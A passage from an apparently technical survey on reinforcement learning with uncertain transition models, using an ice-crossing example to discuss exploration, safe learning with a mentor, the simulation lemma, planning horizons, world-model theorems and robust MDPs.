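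Premise 2 is true of the highest mutual information that any environment could provide, which requires deterministic transitions that lead to different places. But the agent can't change p in its own environment, although it can change its estimates, its routes and how it divides the world into states.

Changing the estimates to raise mutual information would be a mistake. Friston and colleagues turn expected free energy into a prior over observation models, which makes models with high mutual information more probable before any data arrive. But a similar prior over transitions would favour fragile ice in the table, whatever the real ice was like. Data would eventually correct this, but until then the model would be more concentrated than the evidence justified.

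Choosing predictable routes works better. An agent that keeps to the detour experiences only transitions whose outcomes are certain, much as the Pong agent learned to avoid the states in which it missed the ball. This doesn't help if the only way to the goal is over the ice.

The argument is most plausible when the agent can also refine its states. Suppose the ice holds on 60 percent of days because it is thick enough on those days. An agent that can see the thickness and includes it in the state can predict every crossing, so H(s′ | s) falls to zero although the ice hasn't changed. But if the ice fails because of cracks that the agent can't see, its best forecast is still a 0.6 probability that the ice will hold.

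### Ignorance and chance

*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) splits an agent's uncertainty about the next state into two terms that add up to the total. The first is the entropy of the transition noise, which is due to chance. The second is the information that the next state carries about the model's parameters, which reflects the agent's ignorance of them. Learning reduces only the second term.

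An agent that considers all values of p equally likely forecasts a safe crossing with probability 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. On average over those values, 0.72 bits come from chance and 0.28 bits from not knowing p. If p is 0.6, about 60 of the first hundred crossings will be safe, and after them not knowing p contributes only about 0.007 bits to the uncertainty about the next crossing. That uncertainty is still 0.97 bits, nearly all of it from chance, which more data won't reduce.

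Learning has made the model accurate without concentrating its probability on one outcome. An inductive planner with a threshold of 0.1 treated the ice as passable when its forecast was 0.5, and it still does after it has learned that p is 0.6. If the ice almost always holds, learning produces the concentration the planner needs. Starting from counts of 1 and 1, 98 safe crossings in a row raise the forecast to 0.99.

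The difference between ignorance and chance also matters for exploration. An agent that seeks out whatever it can't predict would keep returning to the ice long after it had learned p. Nuijten and de Vries avoid this by assuming that the noise is equally strong for every state and action, so that plans differ only in how much the agent would learn from them. That assumption would be wrong for an agent choosing between unreliable ice and a safe detour.

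### What the data cost

The standard error of an estimated probability is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of trials. At p = 0.6, the agent needs 24 crossings to reduce the standard error to 0.1, and about ten of them will end in a fall. It needs 2,400 crossings to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

If a fall is final, the agent will almost certainly not collect this much data. At p = 0.6, it crosses safely an average of 1.5 times before falling, and its chance of surviving 24 crossings is about one in 210,000.

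The survivors are also likely to be misled, since they have only seen the ice hold. About 13 percent of agents cross safely four times in a row, which is enough for an agent that started from counts of 1 and 1 to judge the ice the better route.

An agent can avoid the falls if it has a simulator that produces a sample of the next state for any state and action. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of samples needed to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

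S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. No method can do better in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), takes eight times as many. For a problem with 360 states and 5 actions, like the Tower of Hanoi, a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.1 give 180 million samples. (The puzzle itself needs far fewer, because one sample of a deterministic move reveals its result.)

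The formula contains the number of state–action pairs but not the number of possible next states for each pair. An agent can therefore find a good policy before it has an accurate estimate of every transition probability. But someone has to build the simulator first, and a simulator of the ice already contains a value for p.

### Planning to learn

Without a simulator, the agent must weigh the risk of trying the ice against the benefit of what it would learn. Bayes-adaptive planning does this by treating the agent's counts as part of the state.

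In principle, no other way of acting has a higher expected reward under the same prior, because the plan includes the best response to everything the agent might learn.

Suppose a fall ends only the current trip, and the agent has many trips to make. It could cross the ice until its first fall and take the detour from then on. Compared with the detour, a safe crossing gains 0.2 and a fall loses 0.8. With a uniform prior over p, this plan beats always taking the detour only if there are at least 78 trips. A Bayes-adaptive planner also considers plans that keep crossing after a fall if many safe crossings came before it. It can therefore try the ice with fewer trips to make, but only if more than 15 further trips remain.

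If the agent can't recover from a fall, having more trips ahead makes the ice less attractive. Suppose the agent plans to use the detour on all later trips, each worth 0.7. With ten later trips, crossing now is worthwhile only if the ice holds with a probability of at least 0.975. With a hundred, the probability must be at least 0.997. An agent that starts from a forecast of 0.5 should therefore never step onto the ice. Its counts stay at 1 and 1, and its model of the ice never improves, even though it is learning as well as it can.

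Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is feasible for one sheet of ice but not in general. In a problem with 360 states and 5 actions, a planner that considers every next state possible must examine 1,800 combinations of action and result to plan one step ahead. To plan three steps ahead, it must examine 5.8 billion sequences of these combinations, each of which leaves the agent with a different record of experience.

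### Optimism about the unknown

An agent can use less computation by assuming that unfamiliar actions have good results until experience shows otherwise. It then tries those actions and either gets the reward or collects data that correct the assumption.

Three well-known methods use this idea. R-max treats every action it has tried fewer than a set number of times as if it led to the highest possible reward. UCRL keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities and plans with the most favourable ones. Posterior sampling draws one model at random from the agent's beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws another.

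An R-max agent keeps crossing the ice until it has made a set number of attempts. An agent that adds two standard errors to its estimate, in the spirit of UCRL, might see 14 safe crossings in 24 attempts. Its optimistic estimate would be 0.78, just below the break-even point of 0.8, so it would switch to the detour. A posterior-sampling agent crosses when the value it draws is above 0.8. With a uniform prior, this happens on one trip in five at first, and on less than 1 percent of trips after the same 24 attempts.

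Chi and colleagues describe what optimism can guarantee for agents that act in repeated episodes. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. In the worst case, no method can keep regret below about √(S · A · H³ · K), where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles this bound, so the average per episode halves.

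UCBVI, an optimistic method, estimates the transition model from data and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. It matches the best possible rate, but only after about S³ · A · H³ episodes, which is about 400 billion episodes with 360 states, 5 actions and 12 steps per episode. A later method, MVP, achieves the best possible rate for any number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Even at that rate, it takes about 2 million episodes in the worst case to reduce the average loss to a tenth of the maximum reward, ignoring constants.

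These guarantees concern reward and don't ensure that the model is accurate everywhere. The agent that gave up on the ice after 24 attempts still has a standard error of 0.1 in its estimate of p, and it has no reason to reduce that error. The guarantees also depend on a fresh start in every episode, which limits the harm from a fall to one episode at most. If falls were final, an R-max agent would still keep trying to cross and, at p = 0.6, would fall on attempt 2.5 on average.

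### An unmapped detour

Active inference agents explore because expected free energy favours plans they would learn from. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, tested whether this exploration is enough for an agent to learn a transition model that changes its route. The task closely resembles the crossing example. The agent moves on a grid of 20 cells and can see where it is. A shortcut of five moves ends with a step over ice that leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. A detour of seven moves always reaches the goal, but the agent doesn't know the results of six of those moves, which Waldeck calls doors. Each episode lasts at most eight steps, after which the agent returns to the start and keeps what it has learned.

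Waldeck started the doors with a flat prior, which makes all 20 cells equally likely to lie behind each door. Under this prior, the detour seems to lead to the goal in time with a probability of only 0.265. A planner that cares only about the goal should therefore choose the ice. Each planner then played 300 episodes under three conditions. It knew the true transition model, kept the flat prior throughout ("frozen"), or updated its counts as it went along:

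| Planner | Known | Frozen | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values information | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Values only the goal | 300 | 146 | 146 |
| Acts at random | 1 | 1 | about 1 |

The numbers are counts of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over three runs in the learned condition. The planner that values information took the detour in every episode. The planner that values only the goal went over the ice in all 300 episodes. It never opened a door, so its model of the doors never changed. Passing through a door once would have raised the probability it assigned to the correct cell from 0.05 to 0.37.

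The first planner's perfect score in the frozen condition is an artefact. Its objective contains two terms that favour the doors. One measures how much the agent would learn about the transition probabilities from a move, and the other measures how unpredictable the next state is, whatever the cause. With a frozen flat prior, the move with the least predictable outcome in every cell is also the next move of the detour, so a planner that favours unpredictable outcomes reaches the goal without learning anything.

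Switching off the second term gives a cleaner test. Without it, the planner reached the goal in all 300 episodes with the known model, in none with the frozen model, and in 298 with the learned model. With the frozen model, it kept returning to the first door because it always expected to gain more information there. With the learned model, the second term alone was also enough for the planner to succeed in all 300 episodes. With both terms off, the planner fell back to about 146 successes.

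Avoiding uncertainty is not enough to make an agent learn. In a second task, the agent knew the transitions and had to learn which observations belong to which cells of a foggy maze. The full planner reached the goal in every episode from about the thirtieth onward. A version that penalized ambiguous observations but placed no value on learning about them bumped into the wall beside the start in every episode.

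Waldeck states three conditions for the method's advantage: the agent must be able to survive exploration, the unknown region must be small enough for its novelty to wear off, and knowing the model must change the route. A harder variant shows why the second condition matters. When Waldeck made all four moves unknown in each of the six cells, the full planner reached the goal in only 35 of 200 episodes. It reached the goal in 159 without the term for unpredictability, and the planner that values only the goal did so in about 98.

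The environment was designed so that the agent could survive exploring it. None of the doors led to the dead end, and the agent would have lost only one episode by entering it. If the agent had needed to learn about the ice instead of the doors, it would have gone onto the ice out of the same curiosity.

Inductive planning with a threshold of 0.1 would do badly in this task. The flat prior gives each cell behind a door a probability of 0.05, so the planner would treat the doors as walls. Learning the doors wouldn't help, because the planner would still take the shortcut across the ice, which counts as passable at p = 0.5 and is two moves shorter.

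Nuijten and de Vries report similar benefits from curiosity in problems where the agent has to learn the whole model, including the states, with neural networks. In its tenth episode, their agent kept a simulated pendulum upright for 75 percent of the steps and balanced a pole on a moving cart for 89 percent. Without the terms that reward gaining information, it didn't reach the goal in its tenth episode in three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random did. A pendulum that falls over can swing up again, so mistakes are survivable in these problems too.

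### When a mistake is final

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show the limits of learning by trial. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent can't tell which is which, so no method can guarantee a good result. An untried action may be the only way to get the high reward, but trying it may leave the agent with low reward for ever.

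Guarantees therefore need some further assumption. Most of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. Some definitions of success make this assumption implicitly, by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell fully meets that standard, because no action there is better than any other.

Other work gives the agent knowledge in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, lists what some of these results require. The agent must know a policy that is safe by some margin, be reset periodically, and be able to observe how dangerous its actions are. On the ice, the agent would have to know about the detour, return to the start after every trip, and hear the ice creak.

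The agent can also get help after a mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns to recognize irreversible states and requests an intervention when the agent is in one. The algorithm still needs thousands of labels of which states are reversible, and someone has to be able to rescue the agent.

### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is pessimistic rather than optimistic. The agent has a prior over a list of possible world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best.

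Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure of a model in which the ice holds with probability 0.9, and gives the remaining 10 percent to a model in which it holds with probability 0.2. At 95 percent pessimism, the agent has to consider both models. Crossing is worth 0.1 in the worse one, so it takes the detour. At 85 percent, it considers only the first model, in which crossing is worth 0.8, so it crosses.

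A pessimistic agent explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent compares its own worst-case value with what the mentor might achieve under a model drawn from the agent's beliefs. The larger the mentor's possible advantage, the more likely the agent is to let the mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

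They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event in advance. The proof compares the true world with a copy that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, the two produce the same data, so the copy keeps its probability relative to the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy among the models it considers, which gives causing the event a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor.

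The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The probability that it causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of belief the agent covers and w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing that this probability is at most 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a period can help by raising the probability of the true model and its copy.

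The guarantee assumes that the agent's lists include the true world, the mentor's policy, and a suitable copy for each event. The method is intractable except for very simple lists. Cohen and Hutter prove what happens in the long run but not how long it takes.

Such an agent may never learn how good the ice is. If its mentor always takes the detour, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cross, even if p is 0.99. It can still improve on a mentor who sometimes takes the better action. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the agent learns to prefer the one that gives more reward.

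### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee covers environments with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice. Two earlier results on reward with a mentor's help required finitely many states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one.

Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment. When it asks for help, the mentor shows which action they would take in the current state. Otherwise, the agent works out which action an ordinary learning algorithm would choose and looks for the most similar earlier state in which the mentor recommended that action. If that state is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the action, and if not, it asks for help.

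This works only if advice carries over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that following advice given for another state changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. Under this assumption, the mentor's advice about ice 11 centimetres thick is probably still good for ice 12 centimetres thick. The assumption fails if safety depends on a crack that the description of the state omits.

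Under this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. But the number of questions can grow almost as fast as the number of steps. For T steps and states with n dimensions, their bound on the share shrinks like T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is 10 percent with two dimensions and 53 percent with ten. With ten dimensions, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to reach 1 percent.

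The agent doesn't need to know how to describe states so that similar ones lie close together, but it must recognize when a state is unfamiliar. The agent also depends on the mentor's quality, since the guarantee only compares the agent's performance with what the mentor would have achieved.

The agent learns which action the mentor would choose, so it does not need to estimate transition probabilities. If the mentor avoids the ice, the agent learns to take the detour without learning p.

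## What a wrong transition model costs

Suppose the agent believes the ice will hold with probability 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6. It expects 0.85 from crossing but gets 0.5 on average, so it overrates its plan by 0.35. It loses only 0.2 by crossing, because the best option, the detour, is worth 0.7.

How much an agent loses depends on whether the error changes its choice:

| Believed p | True p | Route | Expected value | True value | Loss |
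|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | ice | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.79 | 0.6 | detour | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | ice | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | detour | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 |

An agent with an estimate of 0.79 is badly wrong about the ice but loses nothing, because it takes the detour anyway. An error of only 0.02 can lead an agent to choose the wrong route, but in that case the two routes are nearly equal, so it loses little. The agent that wrongly distrusts good ice loses 0.15 on every trip and has no way to notice, because the detour gives it exactly what it expected.

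### The simulation lemma

Small errors accumulate over longer routes. Suppose a route crosses ten sheets of ice that each hold with probability 0.95, but the model estimates this probability as 0.99. The model then gives the route a 90 percent chance of success, when the true chance is 60 percent. With forty sheets, the model's estimate is 67 percent and the true chance is 13 percent.

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a fixed policy's value when an agent calculates it with a wrong model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor γ no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The model's L1 error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of the next states. In the opening example, it is 0.35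 for the hut plus 0.35 for the pit, or 0.7. Let e be the largest L1 error in any state.

Write V and P for the true values and transition probabilities under the policy, and V̂ and P̂ for the model's. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] · V̂(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the error from the next step alone. The model has moved at most e/2 of the probability from some next states to others, and their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γe/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum contains the errors in the values of the next states. If D is the largest error in any state, this part is at most γD. Therefore

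D ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, which gives D ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

The square in the denominator makes the error bound grow quickly as the horizon lengthens. With e = 0.01, the agent can misjudge a policy by at most 0.45 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, but by up to 49.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. Errors in the rewards matter much less. Misstating every reward by 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error at γ = 0.99.

The lemma exaggerates for long horizons. At γ = 0.999 and e = 0.01 it allows an error of 4,995, although no policy is worth more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the derivation lets the model misplace another e/2 of the probability at every step, which after 200 steps comes to all of it. They track instead how much the true and the predicted distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e/2 of the overlap survives each step,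 so after 200 steps at least 37 percent of the probability is still in the right place. Their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)) if the rewards are known:

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

This bound cannot be made smaller, because Lobel and Parr describe a case that reaches it. The agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a 0.5 percent chance per step of slipping into a state with no reward and no exit. The agent's estimate would be just as wrong if the risk were real and the model left it out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees have to come from the way agents train their models, since a closer analysis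 of the same errors cannot improve the bound.

The errors above are in estimating the value of a single policy. An agent that picks the policy with the highest value under its model can lose up to twice as much, because it may underrate the policy that is actually best and overrate the one it picks.

### When errors do less damage

Lobel and Parr's worst case depends on the slip being permanent. If the agent returned to the good state with probability 0.5 at each step, the same error at γ = 0.99 would change the value by about 1 instead of 33.

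An error is also harmless if it only shifts probability between states of equal value. If the model overestimates the value of two routes by the same amount, the agent still picks the better one.

Finally, the lemma assumes that every error pushes the value in the same direction. Errors from a limited sample are usually too high in some states and too low in others, so they partly cancel when the agent evaluates a given policy, but not when it uses the same estimates to choose one.

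### Errors that flatter a plan

A planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value. That plan may be good, but it may also be one whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54σ too high. With a hundred plans, it is 2.51σ too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

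Suppose a lake has ten sheets of ice, each of which holds with probability 0.6. The break-even probability for crossing is 0.8, so the agent should take the detour. But if it has watched ten crossings of each sheet and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, it will cross if any sheet has held at least nine times. A single sheet has a 5 percent chance of holding that often, while the chance that at least one of the ten does is 38 percent. Having more routes to choose from therefore makes the agent much more likely to cross the ice.

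An accurate prior would prevent this. If the agent's prior matched how firm the sheets on such lakes are, its forecast for a sheet with nine safe crossings out of ten would equal the average true probability of a safe crossing among sheets with that record. The forecast would then be right on average however the agent had picked the sheet. The uniform prior, which doesn't fit this lake, gives a forecast of 10/12, or 0.83, and the agent still crosses.

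The same thing happens in learned world models, where a planner may compare thousands of action sequences. PETS, for example, samples action sequences, scores them with an ensemble of neural networks and carries out the first action of the best sequence. MBPO simulates only short stretches from states the agent has visited. According to Nuijten and de Vries, the model's uncertainty in such methods serves mainly to keep the planner from exploiting the model's errors.

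### Planning less far ahead

Errors build up with the horizon, so an agent with a poor model may do better if it plans less far ahead. According to the 2022 survey, some methods simulate fewer than ten steps in a learned model because the error grows quadratically.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the benefit of short horizons as protection against overfitting. The agent estimates a model from data and then plans as if the estimate were true. It may plan with a lower discount factor than the one used to score it. With a planning discount of 0, it takes the highest immediate reward in each state, so if the rewards are known, errors in the transition model can't affect it. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on the transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions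 there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough discount factor at least 256 of them could be the best. The more candidates there are, the more likely errors are to make a bad one look good.

Their bound on the loss has two parts. The first covers the loss from giving too little weight to later rewards, and it shrinks as the planning discount rises. The second covers the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with the planning discount and shrinks with more data.

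To find which discount factor works best when planning with an estimated model, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, in which each action could lead to five different states. For each problem, they drew 1,000 datasets of each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions). They estimated a model from each dataset, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and scored the resulting policies in the true problem with a discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. This corresponds to planning about two or three steps ahead, although the score covered about a hundred steps.

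As the planning discount factor rose, the policies performed steadily better in the estimated model, but their true performance improved at first and then got worse.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the agent had a correct model but could only sample from it. On RockSample, a standard test problem, a tree-search planner did best at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

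An agent doesn't know in advance which planning horizon is best for its data. Jiang and colleagues had it hold back part of the data, build a second model from that part, and use that model to compare policies planned with different horizons. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data tested. But the second model is also an estimate, and the values it gives can be biased even if its transition probabilities are unbiased.

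When a fall only returns the agent to the start, the ice route is worth 1 − 0.1/p, or 0.833 at p = 0.6. If the agent's estimate of p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the agent will value the route at either 0.8 or 0.857. These values average 0.829, a slight downward bias, even though the estimates of p average 0.6. With estimates of 0.59 and 0.61, the gap between the two values is about ten times smaller and the bias about a hundred times smaller. Jiang and colleagues cite Mannor and colleagues (2007) for the general finding that, with enough data, the bias matters much less than the random error.

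A shorter horizon is not always safer. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, every state gave some reward, so a planner that looked only two steps ahead could still do fairly well. In the crossing example, the safe route is the longer one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the hut is worth half its full value after one step and an eighth after three, so the planner prefers the ice at any p above 0.1, even with a perfect model.

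The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. The agent learned good policies from less experience than methods that don't adjust the horizon this way.

### Transfers to intensive care

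Hospitals face a version of the crossing problem when a patient on an ordinary ward might deteriorate and staff must decide whether to move the patient to intensive care early or wait. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) models the patient's health as an MDP and cites evidence that early transfers can lower the risk of death and shorten hospital stays. But intensive care has few beds, and in simulations, transferring patients too readily increased occupancy, which is associated with worse outcomes.

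The best point to transfer a patient depends on how likely patients in each condition are to get worse, which hospitals have to estimate from past cases. Serious deterioration is rare, so the estimates can be poor even with a lot of data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients in a certain condition deteriorated within a day. The estimated risk is 2 percent with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the true risk could easily be 1.2 or 2.8 percent. A policy based on the estimate leaves some patients on the ward who should have moved if the true risk is 2.8 percent, and fills beds that other patients need more if it is 1.2 percent.

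The risk of crossing the ice is also hardest to judge when falls are rare. An agent that has crossed safely a hundred times can't tell whether the chance of a fall on each crossing is one in a thousand or one in two hundred. If a fall is final, the agent will last about 1,000 crossings on average at the lower rate and about 200 at the higher one.

### Whether a competent agent must have an accurate model

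An agent with a wrong model can still choose well, as the table at the start showed. Some agents don't use an explicit model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it. Many current agents learn directly which actions work. This might suggest that an agent can be good at reaching its goals without knowing the transition probabilities.

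Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is impossible for an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals. Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition model, whether or not it has an explicit one. Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the hut, returning to the start and reaching the hut again, and the agent may have a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that one can then work out every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

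√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose again that a fall only returns the agent to the start. The agent attempts ten crossings of the ice, and its first action commits it to betting either that at most r crossings will succeed or that more than r will. At p = 0.6, the chance of at most five successes is 37 percent and the chance of at most six is 62 percent. A perfectly competent agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 5 and on "at most r" when r is 6. A switch at that point implies that p is between about 0.55 and 0.65. Longer series of crossings narrow this range. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which widens it.

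*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler bets, such as a choice between "two safe crossings in a row" and "one fall". At p = 0.6, their chances are 0.36 and 0.4, so the agent should bet on the fall, and that choice would show that p is below 0.618. With these bets, the error shrinks faster as the depth n grows, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

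Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could handle longer goals, and the models reconstructed from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error still fell with depth at about the rate in the formula, which suggests that good average performance is enough.

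Nayebi (2026) proves a result of that kind in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The result requires only a low average loss over a suitable set of bets, and it covers agents that choose partly at random.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees its state and can reach every state from every other. The original crossing doesn't meet the last condition because an agent that falls into the pit can't get out, so no one can test it on ten crossings in a row. An agent there can make the best choice on every trip while knowing only that p is below 0.8.

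The error bound is also loose for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 100 and δ = 0.1 is 0.005, five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not need to learn such transitions, but these may be the ones that matter most in intensive care or on a frozen lake.

The theorem also does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent choosing between two sheets of ice, for example, has to know which is firmer, but not how firm either one is. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the transition probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

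The theorem also doesn't support Friston and colleagues' claim that transition models become concentrated. If the ice holds with probability 0.6, a competent agent's bets will reveal a probability of 0.6.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They prove that any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This affects Richens and colleagues' definition of competence more than their proof, because their method uses only n particular goals. But it supports the more modest approach of testing one transition at a time. For example, an agent completing a task on a website may depend on a few steps, such as logging in or submitting a form, and can be wrong about much of the rest.

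Lu and colleagues' test offers the agent a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. With P = 0.6, n = 10 and δ = 0.1, it guarantees an error below 0.09, compared with 0.24 under the earlier bound. Part of this error doesn't shrink as n grows, so the earlier bound is better beyond a depth of about 550. The test also checks the agent's answers against the true probability, so it can confirm that an agent understands a transition only if the tester already knows that probability.

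### Agents that cannot see their state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see its state. Cifuentes shows that the theorem still holds if the goals refer to the hidden states. An agent may then reach a goal without noticing. One of the best policies for these goals is to place the right bet and then move at random, because random movement eventually produces all the attempts the bet requires. This works only because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delay were penalized, as it is in the crossing example. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the hidden world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probability.

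Nayebi uses goals about observations and finds that simple bets reveal too little. An agent betting on whether the ice will hold bets yes whether it thinks p is 0.6 or 0.9. Offering it a choice between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning can distinguish the two cases. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spread between 0 and 1, perfect choices determine the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05. The original crossing is a choice of this kind with only one lottery, so the agent's route shows only whether it thinks p is above or below 0.8.

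The agent learns the probabilities of future observations this way, and different hidden worlds may share the same probabilities. Nayebi also proves that a competent agent must remember the parts of its past that matter for its predictions. If the ice looks the same in winter and during the thaw, an agent that bets well in both has to keep track of the season. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers the related case of an agent that isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to store whatever it learns about the environment in its memory.

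### Models that are right only about values

Most agents have a limited range of goals, and their models can safely be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those goals. Suppose half of those who fall through the ice land in the pit and half on a ledge with no way out, which is also worth 0. At p = 0.6, each outcome has a probability of 0.2. A model that omits the ledge and gives the pit a probability of 0.4 has an L1 error of 0.4, but it correctly values the ice at 0.5. The first sum in the derivation of the simulation lemma is zero because the model has only moved probability between states of equal value.

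Reinforcement learning researchers call two models value equivalent if they lead to the same values for the policies in question. An agent can try to learn a model that is value equivalent to its environment, as MuZero does by learning to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reproduce the board. This can save a lot of effort when most of what the agent sees is irrelevant to its success.

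A value-equivalent model may stop working when the goal changes. If a rescue team starts to collect people from the ledge, landing there becomes better than landing in the pit, and an agent whose model omits the ledge undervalues the ice. Richens and colleagues' theorem is about an agent with so many goals that almost every difference between states matters to at least one of them. An agent that only ever has to reach the hut can use a much rougher model, because any estimate of p on the correct side of 0.8 leads to the right choice.

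## Planning with a set of transition models

An agent that can only place p between 0.7 and 0.99 doesn't know whether p is above or below 0.8. It can still plan with this uncertainty set, but it needs a rule for comparing routes whose values depend on p.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but a set of transition models instead of a single one. The value of a policy is its expected reward under whichever model in the set is worst for it, and the agent looks for the policy whose worst value is highest. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the transition probabilities from the set to keep the reward low.

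Planning with a set of transition models goes back at least to Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They considered a max-min version, which assumes the worst model; a max-max version, which assumes the best; and a Bayesian version, which averages over models. They used the first two as lower and upper bounds when searching for the Bayesian policy.

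Inductive planning and planning with the strong preimage, neither of which uses probabilities, are extreme cases of max-max and max-min planning. If the set contains every distribution over the possible next states, p can be anything from 0 to 1. Max-max planning then crosses the ice, as inductive planning does, because the ice might always hold, while max-min planning takes the detour, as planning with the strong preimage does, because the ice might never hold.

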